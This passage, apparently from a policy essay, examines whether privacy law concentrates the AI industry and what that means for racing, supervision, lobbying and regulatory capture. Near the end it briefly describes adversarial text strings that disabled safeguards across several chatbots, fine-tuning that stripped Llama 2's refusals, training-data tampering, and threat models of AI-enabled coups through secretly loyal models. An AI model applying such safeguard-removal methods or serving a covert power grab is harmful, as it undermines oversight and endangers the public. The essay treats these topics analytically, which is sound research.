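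The Council's article on pseudonymised data may be more useful to an entrant. A start-up could buy records from which the seller had removed the names, and the GDPR would not apply to the start-up as long as it couldn't work out who the people were. It would apply again if the start-up passed the records to someone who could. This would make it easier to trade data, and in the model by Canayaz and colleagues, limits on that trade hurt data-hungry firms with few customers. But this approach works better for tables of purchases than for conversations, where people reveal who they are in what they write. The start-up would also need a seller willing to supply a future rival.

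### Limits on combining data

Some rules directly limit the incumbents' data advantage. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law whose main duties have applied since March 2024, covers only "gatekeepers", very large companies that control important platforms. The first six were Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. A gatekeeper may not combine personal data from one of its main platforms with data from its other services unless the user agrees. If the user refuses, it may repeat the request only once a year. Gatekeepers cannot rely on legitimate interest instead of consent, so Article 88bis would not let them combine this data without the user's agreement.

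The Commission has enforced the rule in advertising. In April 2025 it fined Meta €200 million for making users either pay for Facebook and Instagram or let Meta combine their data for personalised advertising.

The DMA's rule on combining data may not restrict AI training. The Cologne court that allowed Meta's training in May 2025 provisionally concluded that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set was not "combining" them, because Meta did not link a particular person's two accounts. If other courts agree, a gatekeeper can pool data from all its services to train a general model. The rule would still matter for a personal assistant that draws on someone's emails, searches and location, since that requires linking one person's records.

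The DMA does not cover every incumbent. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the first companies designated as gatekeepers. A rule that restrained only Google and Meta could therefore help OpenAI and Anthropic as much as it helped a newcomer.

### Portability in practice

People rarely use the GDPR's right to take their data to another service, partly because of how the law defines it. The right covers data that a person has provided, but not what the company has inferred from it. It applies only if the company processes the data on the basis of consent or a contract, which excludes data held purely under legitimate interest. And although the old service must hand over the data in a usable format, no new service has to accept it.

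The DMA goes further by requiring gatekeepers to provide free tools for continuous, real-time transfers, including to another company that the user has authorised. A user could connect a new assistant to an old account once, instead of downloading a file every few months.

The incumbent still has more data for training a model. If 1% of a platform's 100 million users moved their data, split evenly among ten entrants, each entrant would have records from 100,000 people. The platform would have records from all 100 million because it keeps its copy.

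Companies that want a rival's users have their own reasons to make switching easy. Anthropic, for example, lets people import what another chatbot has remembered about them. This removes one reason people stay with a familiar assistant, and it requires only a little text from each person.

### Sharing Google's search data

A court can also order an incumbent to share data without waiting for its users to act. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. In September 2025 he refused to break up the company but ordered it to give qualified competitors a single snapshot of part of its search index, the catalogue of web pages behind its results. Google must also give them data on how people use the search engine, such as what they typed and which results they clicked. It does not have to share its advertising data.

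Google could still use the data after sharing it, but its users never agreed to give their searches to other companies. Google must therefore protect their privacy before it shares the data, with advice from a committee of technical experts. Recipients must meet security standards and show that they intend to compete in search.

Europe's experience shows how much depends on those conditions. The DMA already requires Google to offer anonymized search data to rival search engines. Google included only searches that at least 30 signed-in users had made over 13 months. DuckDuckGo, one of those rivals, complained that this left out about 99% of searches. Rare searches are more likely to reveal who made them, but they are also where a small search engine most needs help, because it has too few users to learn the answers itself. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google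 must share and whether providers of AI chatbots can ask for it.

The American order has run into delays, which large companies can afford. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to suspend the data sharing during the appeal. The Justice Department, which had originally asked for tougher measures, filed its own appeal in February.

If the data does reach competitors, they may not be small. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, testified in 2025 that access to Google's search data would help his company build a better product faster, and that Google had turned down its request for a partnership. OpenAI has the engineers and computing power to use such data at once, while a start-up would first have to find the money to process it. Forcing a platform to share its data could therefore strengthen the leading model developers against Google without making it much easier for anyone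 else to join them.

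## Do fewer developers mean less racing and easier supervision?

If privacy law leaves fewer companies able to build the most capable models, that might be good for safety. Vipra and Korinek, who mostly worry about concentration in AI, accept that a developer facing less competition may release products more slowly and invest more in safety research. Governments may also find it easier to supervise a few firms, and those firms may agree on limits more easily and have more money for precautions. Each of these claims holds only under certain conditions.

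### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals its safety level, and if the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

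A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and enmity is 1, so the follower gets nothing if the leader wins. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below 0.2. Even a 20% chance of success would be worth taking. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, because the follower then couldn't overtake it even with no precautions. The leader would then win, with a 70% chance of disaster.

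If enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6. The follower would have to go below 0.3 to overtake, which would give it less than a 30% chance of success. Letting the leader win is at least as good for the follower, because it then has a 60% chance of getting half the value of its own success. The probability of disaster falls to 40%. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

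### More teams, more enmity, more information

The result also depends on what the teams know. With *µ* at 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these average probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
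| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, reducing enmity between teams never increases the risk, and the risk is lower when teams know less about capabilities. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but not always. When *µ* is 6, skill matters much more than cutting corners. If enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five then reduces the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the same change raises the risk from 8% to 19%.

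When capabilities are public, the number of teams matters only because having more teams makes a close second more likely. Teams behind the second don't affect the risk. Two close rivals can therefore be much more dangerous than a crowded market with a clear leader. At an enmity of 1, the probability of disaster is 40% if the leader has a capability of 0.9 and its nineteen followers have at most 0.3, but 95% if there are just two teams, at 0.9 and 0.85.

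Compliance costs and limits on data sales mainly burden small firms, while OpenAI and Anthropic are roughly tied for the lead. Keeping distant followers out of the market would do little to reduce racing between those two, which weakens the safety argument for a privacy law that favours incumbents. Excluding firms would help only if one of them would otherwise have caught up, as xAI did.

### When a close race is safer

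In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck, so a better score only improves a team's chances. It calls a race "decisive" if a small lead makes victory much more likely, and finds that decisive races are usually more dangerous.

They also partly reverse the earlier finding about information. Rivals compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. On balance, making capabilities public is safer than letting each side know only its own, except in a highly decisive race. The commercial race in AI doesn't look very decisive, since the leader often changes and customers can switch. But a developer might think that a small lead would become permanent once its AI could speed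 up its own research, and would then behave as if the race were decisive.

A close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states that learn more about a technology over time and decide whether to use it now or wait until it is safer. If the states are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly capable, the trailing state risks using an unsafe version, and the danger falls if it catches up. If they are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is weak, it doesn't use a risky version unless it catches up.

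*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern among people who had to choose between safe and unsafe development. So a law that held back a strong developer without removing it from the race might make it more reckless. This is speculative because the model describes states and the experiment tested individuals, whereas a company has shareholders, employees and customers who may object to that risk.

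### Fewer labs or a common rule?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to model the effect of having fewer labs. In the model, labs divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. The race runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that finishes sooner is more likely to win a commercial prize, but rushing leaves less time to learn how to make the technology safe.

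| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| A common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. With an assumption of 25%, the common rule reduces the risk to 3.8%. The comparison between rows is more useful than the figures themselves. Going from three labs to two removes 22 percentage points of risk, while a common rule removes 69. Going from five labs to four changes nothing, because the labs already spend as much on capability research as the model allows.

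One lab can't achieve much by slowing down alone. If it follows the common rule while its two rivals do as they like, they reduce their research from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, and that drop is about a quarter of what a rule for everyone would bring.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms make the race riskier. In their model, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and adding firms shifts more of it from safety to speed. If there are enough firms, all of them keep racing even though each expects winning to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

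They don't conclude that governments should simply reduce the number of firms. A publicly funded developer that put safety first could lower the risk, even though it would add a competitor. They are also more optimistic than Gan about a company that credibly commits to caution, because they expect its rivals to slow down in response.

In Gan's model, another way to slow the race without removing anyone from it is for every lab to publish its discoveries immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and all would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Real labs publish late and keep some results secret. Publishing everything would also help foreign rivals, an effect the model leaves out.

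Foreign rivals are a problem for the whole argument, because mergers among American developers would not end the competition with China, where developers are only months behind. President Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In the 2013 model's terms, the mergers would reduce the number of teams but leave the pair with perhaps the greatest enmity.

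Even two firms may fail to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at any time. If the danger is low enough, they race at full speed and, if they start tied, can't sustain a permanent agreement to go slower. They respond to the danger they perceive, so two overconfident developers might race when they shouldn't.

### Registering, inspecting and stopping developers

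The EU already supervises the largest models more strictly than others. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

Supervision is easier when the list of developers is short. A supervisor with 60 technical experts could assign 12 to each of five developers, but only two to each of 30. However, the list depends on computing power, not market share. A start-up that trains a small model isn't on it, so keeping that start-up out of the market would save the supervisor almost no work. Supervision gets easier only if fewer developers are at or near the frontier.

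In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could stop a leading developer. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) also reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government had officially asked only for voluntary cooperation.

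The withdrawal worked because Anthropic was subject to American law and controlled access to its models, and the number of other developers had little to do with it. Once a developer has let people download a model, as DeepSeek has, no government can recall every copy. Ten developers that keep their models on their own servers may therefore be easier to stop than two that release them for download.

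Stopping one developer also doesn't stop a race. For 19 days, Anthropic's competitors could keep selling their best models, and its customers could switch to them. With only one or two developers, an order to withdraw a model would slow the whole industry more, but it would also disrupt many more businesses, so a government might be reluctant to issue it.

Ease of inspection depends on how much access developers give as well as how many developers there are. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. The company plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Skilled evaluators are scarce, so such an arrangement would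 be easier to extend to five developers than to 50. But it is voluntary, and having fewer competitors would not oblige a company to give evaluators access.

### Agreeing on limits

A small industry is at least easier to bring together. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Gan, it contains no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

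Two months later, OpenAI suggested going further. On 23 November, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki wanted developers to adopt shared limits based on perplexity, which is another way of expressing a model's loss. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable AI may become relative to people and requiring developers to show adequate safeguards before each step up.

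In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI wants its competitors to accept the same limits, but it does not ask for fewer competitors. It credits competition with giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, offered to work on shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures for loss. But Kaplan warned that basing a limit on loss has drawbacks that a complete system would need to reduce. Reinforcement learning does not affect loss, so a developer could use it to keep improving a model that had already reached the limit.

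Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives an idea of how much progress perplexity misses. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best ones. If leading developers' private models behave similarly, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Even that could give safety researchers valuable time, though developers might find faster ways around a cap once they had a reason to look.

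Sharing measurements also reveals who is ahead. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who acknowledged that the figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". In the 2013 model, that kind of knowledge can make a race more dangerous. But without it, no lab could check whether the others were keeping to a limit, and in Gan's model a lab that secretly speeds up still improves its chance of winning.

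Competition law could be another obstacle. If rivals agree to delay better products, their customers lose something, whatever the motive. American courts treat price-fixing as illegal in itself, but judge many other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. According to Gan, Justice Department guidance applies this approach to qualifying research ventures and to the development of standards. An agreement on how to test models would probably be easier to defend than one that caps their capabilities.

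Gan thinks it makes sense to treat rules on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless. Even the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns, because the companies promised to meet regularly to set standards. Gan cites a warning about such meetings from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

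Concentration makes harmful agreements easier as well as helpful ones. Three companies that can monitor each other's research can probably monitor each other's prices too. Their enthusiasm for a limit proves little about their motives, since the common rule in Gan's model also maximises the labs' joint payoff. A limit set by law would avoid the need for a private agreement and could also bind newcomers.

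### Do larger developers spend more on safety?

A company with little competition could use its profits to pay for more safety research, but it might not. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider of AI and the firms that build products on it. In the model, competition over safety encourages those firms to invest more in it but also lowers the profits that pay for the investment. With fewer competitors, firms could therefore have more money for safety but less reason to spend it.

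The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives some support to both sides. Firms that invest heavily in reducing risks may lose ground to faster rivals, which is an argument for less competition. But many of the possible harms fall on people who are neither a developer's customers nor its shareholders, so even a monopolist has little financial reason to prevent those harms unless the law makes it pay for them.

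The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asks outside experts to grade developers for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai got a D, and Alibaba a D−. Size did not predict the grade. Google's parent company was far larger than Anthropic or OpenAI, yet Google DeepMind got a lower grade than both. Meta got the same grade as DeepSeek despite its very large advertising income.

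Eight companies are too few to settle the question, and the index relies heavily on what they publish about their policies. It also leaves out the small start-ups that privacy law is most likely to affect. Still, the grades don't fit the idea that wealth alone makes a developer careful, and the priorities of a company's leaders may matter more.

### What banks can and can't teach

Banking offers more data, because economists have long asked whether a few large banks are safer than many small ones. *Bank concentration, competition, and crises* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, 2006) covers 69 countries from 1980 to 1997 and finds that banking crises were less likely where a few banks dominated. Large banks can spread their loans more widely, their profits give them a cushion against losses, and supervisors may find a small number of banks easier to watch.

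The same study found that rules restricting competition were associated with more crises. Concentration and a lack of competition are therefore different things, and the apparent benefit of having a few large banks may not come from protecting them against rivals. Boyd and De Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, suggest that such protection could backfire because banks with market power charge higher interest, which pushes their borrowers into riskier projects.

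That distinction applies to privacy law, which would concentrate the AI industry by raising barriers to entry. The banking evidence gives little reason to expect that kind of concentration to improve safety.

The analogy is weakest on diversification. A bank that lends to more people spreads its risk, because they are unlikely to all default at once. A developer that supplies the same model to more customers concentrates risk, because one flaw can affect all of them on the same day. Vipra and Korinek list this among the dangers of relying on a few models throughout the economy. Bank supervisors can also learn from records of hundreds of bank failures, while nobody has yet seen the kind of AI catastrophe described in these theoretical models.

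## Does concentration weaken regulators and outside scrutiny?

If there were five AI developers instead of fifty, each would probably be richer, better connected and harder to replace. Those advantages could help them weaken the rules or escape punishment. A privacy law that protected incumbents could therefore make safety oversight worse, even though a government may find fewer companies easier to watch.

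### What counts as capture

Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) is the classic account of regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own benefit. Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over who may enter its market, because limiting entry keeps the benefit for existing firms, whereas new firms would claim a share of a cash subsidy. By 1971, for example, the US airline licensing body had not admitted any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

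Stigler overclaimed when he wrote that industries acquire regulation "as a rule", according to an essay in ProMarket. His own evidence also shows that political influence doesn't simply increase with company size. When the United States limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, while the largest received 3.8%.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Weak rules can therefore count as well as barriers to entry, but lobbying that fails does not. In early 2024 they held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy and asked how companies influence it:

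| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it as important |
|---|---|
| Steering which problems policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence on academics, for example through funding | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Technical or social status | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using policy against their competitors. One of the three doubted that regulation could add much of a barrier when a single training run costs billions. But a former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might want its existing practices written into law so that its rivals would have to match them.

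Privacy law may already have served as a model for this. Vipra and Korinek note that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described the GDPR as a template for regulating AI. Some analysts suspect that Google liked the GDPR because smaller companies found it harder to comply with.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), found 249 examples of capture patterns in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The most common type included the claim that regulation stifles innovation. The articles are evidence of what companies and their allies say, but only weak evidence that their arguments changed any law.

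People can also use the risk of capture to argue against regulating at all. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns lawmakers against haste because capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources. But a powerful developer may want there to be no rules. Wei and colleagues also point out that some companies accuse others of seeking capture when it suits them.

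### Why fewer firms might lobby harder

Lobbying is worth more to a firm with few competitors. *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) explains this with a model in which firms lobby for a rule that raises demand for their products, such as a barrier to a competing product. Competition among the firms then passes part of the benefit to customers through lower prices, so firms with fewer competitors keep more of it.

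In the model, the market price is *A* + *R* − *Q*, where *A* is the size of the market, *R* is the effect of the rule and *Q* is the industry's total output. Each unit costs 1 to make. Suppose *A* is 11 and lobbying raises *R* from 0 to 1:

| Number of firms | Extra profit per firm | Extra profit for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 4.67 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 2.92 |

A monopolist would therefore pay up to nine times as much for the rule as any one of five competitors would, and it could not rely on other firms to do the lobbying.

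The researchers tested the idea on mergers between American companies from 1999 to 2017. After the average merger, the companies spent 15% to 35% more on lobbying, or $70,000 to $180,000 more every six months. The increase was larger when the companies were big or in the same industry. The researchers found little sign that the companies had started lobbying more before the merger to get it approved.

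This supports the theory, though companies that choose to merge may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure. They also cite a 2023 study by McCarty and Shahshahani that found no strong link between how concentrated an industry is and how concentrated its lobbying is. A privacy law that keeps start-ups out might have a smaller effect than a merger because it doesn't combine two companies' budgets.

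### What AI companies spent in 2026

AI lobbying is growing quickly. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. In the first quarter of 2026, 11 large technology companies spent $20 million on federal lobbying of all kinds, including $7.1 million by Meta, according to a count by the reform group Issue One reported in Fortune (2026).

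The model developers are catching up in lobbying spending. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter, and more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to the watchdog POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

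The industry also spent heavily on the November 2026 elections through super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not give money directly to candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts the total at $79 million across 68 congressional seats. The money came from two opposing networks:

- Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides the states' laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor.
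- Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Anthropic itself gave millions to a related non-profit, on condition that none of it went towards elections.

The spending led to few clear victories. In a New York primary, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also reports that the groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into wins.

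Election results may understate the networks' influence, because a legislator who fears an expensive campaign might drop a bill without anyone noticing. Still, voters' hostility to AI seems to have limited what the networks could do with their money. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge.

### Small firms and investors lobby too

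Having more competitors does not necessarily reduce the pressure on regulators. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have imposed safety duties only on developers of the most expensive models. Start-ups and venture capitalists, including Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up funder Y Combinator, still opposed it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes broad opposition from technology companies and only hedged support from Anthropic.

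Europe offers a similar case. Mistral, then a very young company, had a former French minister among its co-founders. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed said he lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. Policymakers can be more sympathetic to lobbying from a small national champion than from Google.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. It predicts that an AI regulator would face pressure from many other groups, including lawyers, doctors and teachers whose work AI threatens. Breaking up the AI industry would not remove that pressure.

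Competition may affect what policymakers hear more than how much lobbying they face. OpenAI's president and Anthropic fund opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, and both companies know how frontier models work. If only one of them existed, legislators would find it harder to get a second opinion from equally knowledgeable people.

### Comparing one developer with another

A regulator can also learn about each firm by comparing it with the others. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), the economist Andrei Shleifer applied this to local monopolies such as water companies, where a regulator cannot see how much each company could save. If the regulator bases each company's price on that company's own costs, the company gains nothing by cutting them. Shleifer proposed basing the price on the average cost of similar companies elsewhere.

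Suppose five companies have costs of €90, €100, €100, €100 and €110 per household, and each may charge the average cost of the other four. The company with the lowest costs may charge €102.50 and earns €12.50 per household. The company with the highest costs may charge only €97.50 and loses €12.50 per household until it cuts its costs.

A safety regulator could use the same idea. Suppose five developers report 3, 3, 4, 4 and 12 serious incidents for every million tasks their AI agents carry out. The last developer's rate is far above the others, so the regulator would have good reason to ask it why. If only the developers with 4 and 12 incidents existed, the regulator could not tell whether one was careless or the other unusually careful.

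The benefit levels off quickly, however. Suppose luck makes each of *n* developers' figures vary independently with a standard deviation of *σ*. The gap between one developer and the average of the others then varies by

*σ* × √(1 + 1/(*n* − 1)).

That is 1.41*σ* with two developers, 1.12*σ* with five and 1.05*σ* with ten. Going from two developers to five helps much more than going from five to ten. A start-up whose small model reads invoices adds almost nothing, because its record isn't comparable with that of a frontier developer. The regulator would lose little information if a privacy law kept such start-ups out.

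Comparing developers doesn't reveal a danger that all of them neglect, and a small group could agree to report as little as possible. Even so, competition authorities take the loss of a comparison seriously in some industries. When large water companies in England and Wales merge, the authority has to consider whether this would make it harder for the water regulator to compare companies.

### When the government is a customer

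A government that relies on a supplier may hesitate to punish it. In July 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had reviewed SpaceX's contracts after President Trump fell out with Elon Musk. Officials concluded that they could not cancel most of the contracts because the Defense Department and NASA needed the company's services. SpaceX has since merged with Musk's AI company, xAI.

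AI developers have been trying to become just as useful to government. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to American federal agencies for $1 for a year, and Google charged less than 50 cents per agency. These prices save public money at first, but agencies that build systems around one model may later find them expensive to change.

A dispute in February 2026 shows that governments can still act when they have alternatives. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

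The six months suggest that even a determined government could not switch immediately. Having another supplier made the punishment possible, which supports the case for competition. But the government was punishing a developer for keeping restrictions on its models, so the power to switch suppliers does not necessarily make AI safer. The order to withdraw Anthropic's models in June also shows that a government can act against a developer it depends on.

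### Could a few people seize power?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe a more extreme danger. Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs the help of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Advanced AI could do their jobs instead, which would remove that check. The three researchers see several ways this could happen:

- A head of state or company replaces human staff with AI systems that obey only that leader.
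- Someone secretly trains models to serve them, and the army or government later adopts those models.
- A small group has exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

Concentration matters most for exclusive access. If several independent developers had similar systems, the others could help a government detect a coup attempt and defend itself. The researchers therefore recommend sharing powerful capabilities with several independent groups. They also want models that refuse to help with coups, and audits that look for secret loyalties.

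The argument depends on AI that can replace much of an army or a government, and institutions may be slow to hand over that much control. Competition between developers also does little to stop a president who already commands the armed forces and can buy AI from any developer.

Having more developers could even increase the risk of a coup, because each has insiders who might attempt one. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a group inside any given developer makes an attempt. With one developer, if half of attempts would succeed, the risk is 0.5%. With five developers, the risk falls to about 0.25% if rivals' systems reduce the chance of success to 5%, but rises to about 1% if they reduce it only to 20%. The number of developers therefore matters less than whether anyone else could stop an attempt.

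### Access for outside researchers

Independent researchers usually need a developer's permission to study its most capable models closely. A company can suspend the account of someone who tests its safeguards, or share details only with researchers it trusts. In March 2024, more than 350 people, including researchers, signed an open letter asking developers to protect good-faith safety testing from account suspensions and lawsuits. Privacy law can also restrict what developers share.

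Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that academics also depend on companies for computing power, which may lead them towards questions that interest those companies. If there are only two or three partners to choose from, a researcher has more to lose by criticising one. With more developers, a researcher refused by one can go to another, although the results may not apply to the first company's models.

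Rivals can also examine each other. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's models. A monopolist would have no rival to test its models. But Vipra and Korinek warned in 2023 that developers might agree to go easy on each other in such tests, which would be easier to arrange in a small industry.

But competition also gives companies a reason to keep secrets. OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it withheld details about GPT-4 in 2023. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which university researchers compile, gave developers an average score of 58 out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. Some of the criteria and companies changed between those years, so the scores are not fully comparable. Still, the number of developers grew over this period, and there is no sign that this made developers more open.

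### Shared faults

Relying on a few models risks hidden biases as well as sudden failures. In an example from Vipra and Korinek, gender stereotypes skew a model's estimates of demand for goods, which misleads manufacturers throughout the economy. An attacker who tampered with a model's training data could also affect every product built on that model.

Suppose 100 hospitals use AI, and any model has a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If all the hospitals use one model, there is a 1% chance that all 100 are affected at once. If ten unrelated models serve ten hospitals each, it is practically impossible for all 100 to be affected at once, but the chance that at least ten are affected rises to almost 10%. On average, one hospital a year is affected either way. Using several models is safer mainly because the unaffected hospitals can take the others' patients.

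In practice, models from different developers are less varied than in this example. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, unrelated errors would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

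An attack developed on one model can also work on others. In 2023, researchers used openly released models to find strings of text that disabled safeguards, and the same strings worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Having more developers would therefore reduce shared faults only if they built their models differently.

### The case for and against open release

Releasing a model for anyone to download addresses several of these problems. Researchers can examine the model without permission, customers can keep using it if the developer cuts them off, and a start-up can build on it without training its own. Vipra and Korinek accept that open models reduce concerns about concentration, but warn that criminals and other malicious users get the same access.

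Opponents of open release stress how easily users can remove safeguards. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent less than $200 on further training that made Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model comply with nearly all the harmful requests they tested. A company that runs a model on its own servers can at least watch for misuse and block the users responsible.

Supporters of open models reply that what matters is how much risk these models add. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) compared that risk with what people could already do using search engines or closed models, and found too little research to measure the difference for most kinds of misuse. That was a fair objection to claims about the models of the time, but the added risk may change as open models become more capable.

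Both sides could accept open release of models that lack the most dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about biological threats from the training data of a fairly small model. The model then resisted attempts to teach it the subject with 300 million tokens of relevant text, and its general abilities did not suffer noticeably. But it could still use this information if someone supplied it in a prompt, so filtering would do less to stop a group that already had the right documents.

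## How do data protection rules affect safety oversight directly?

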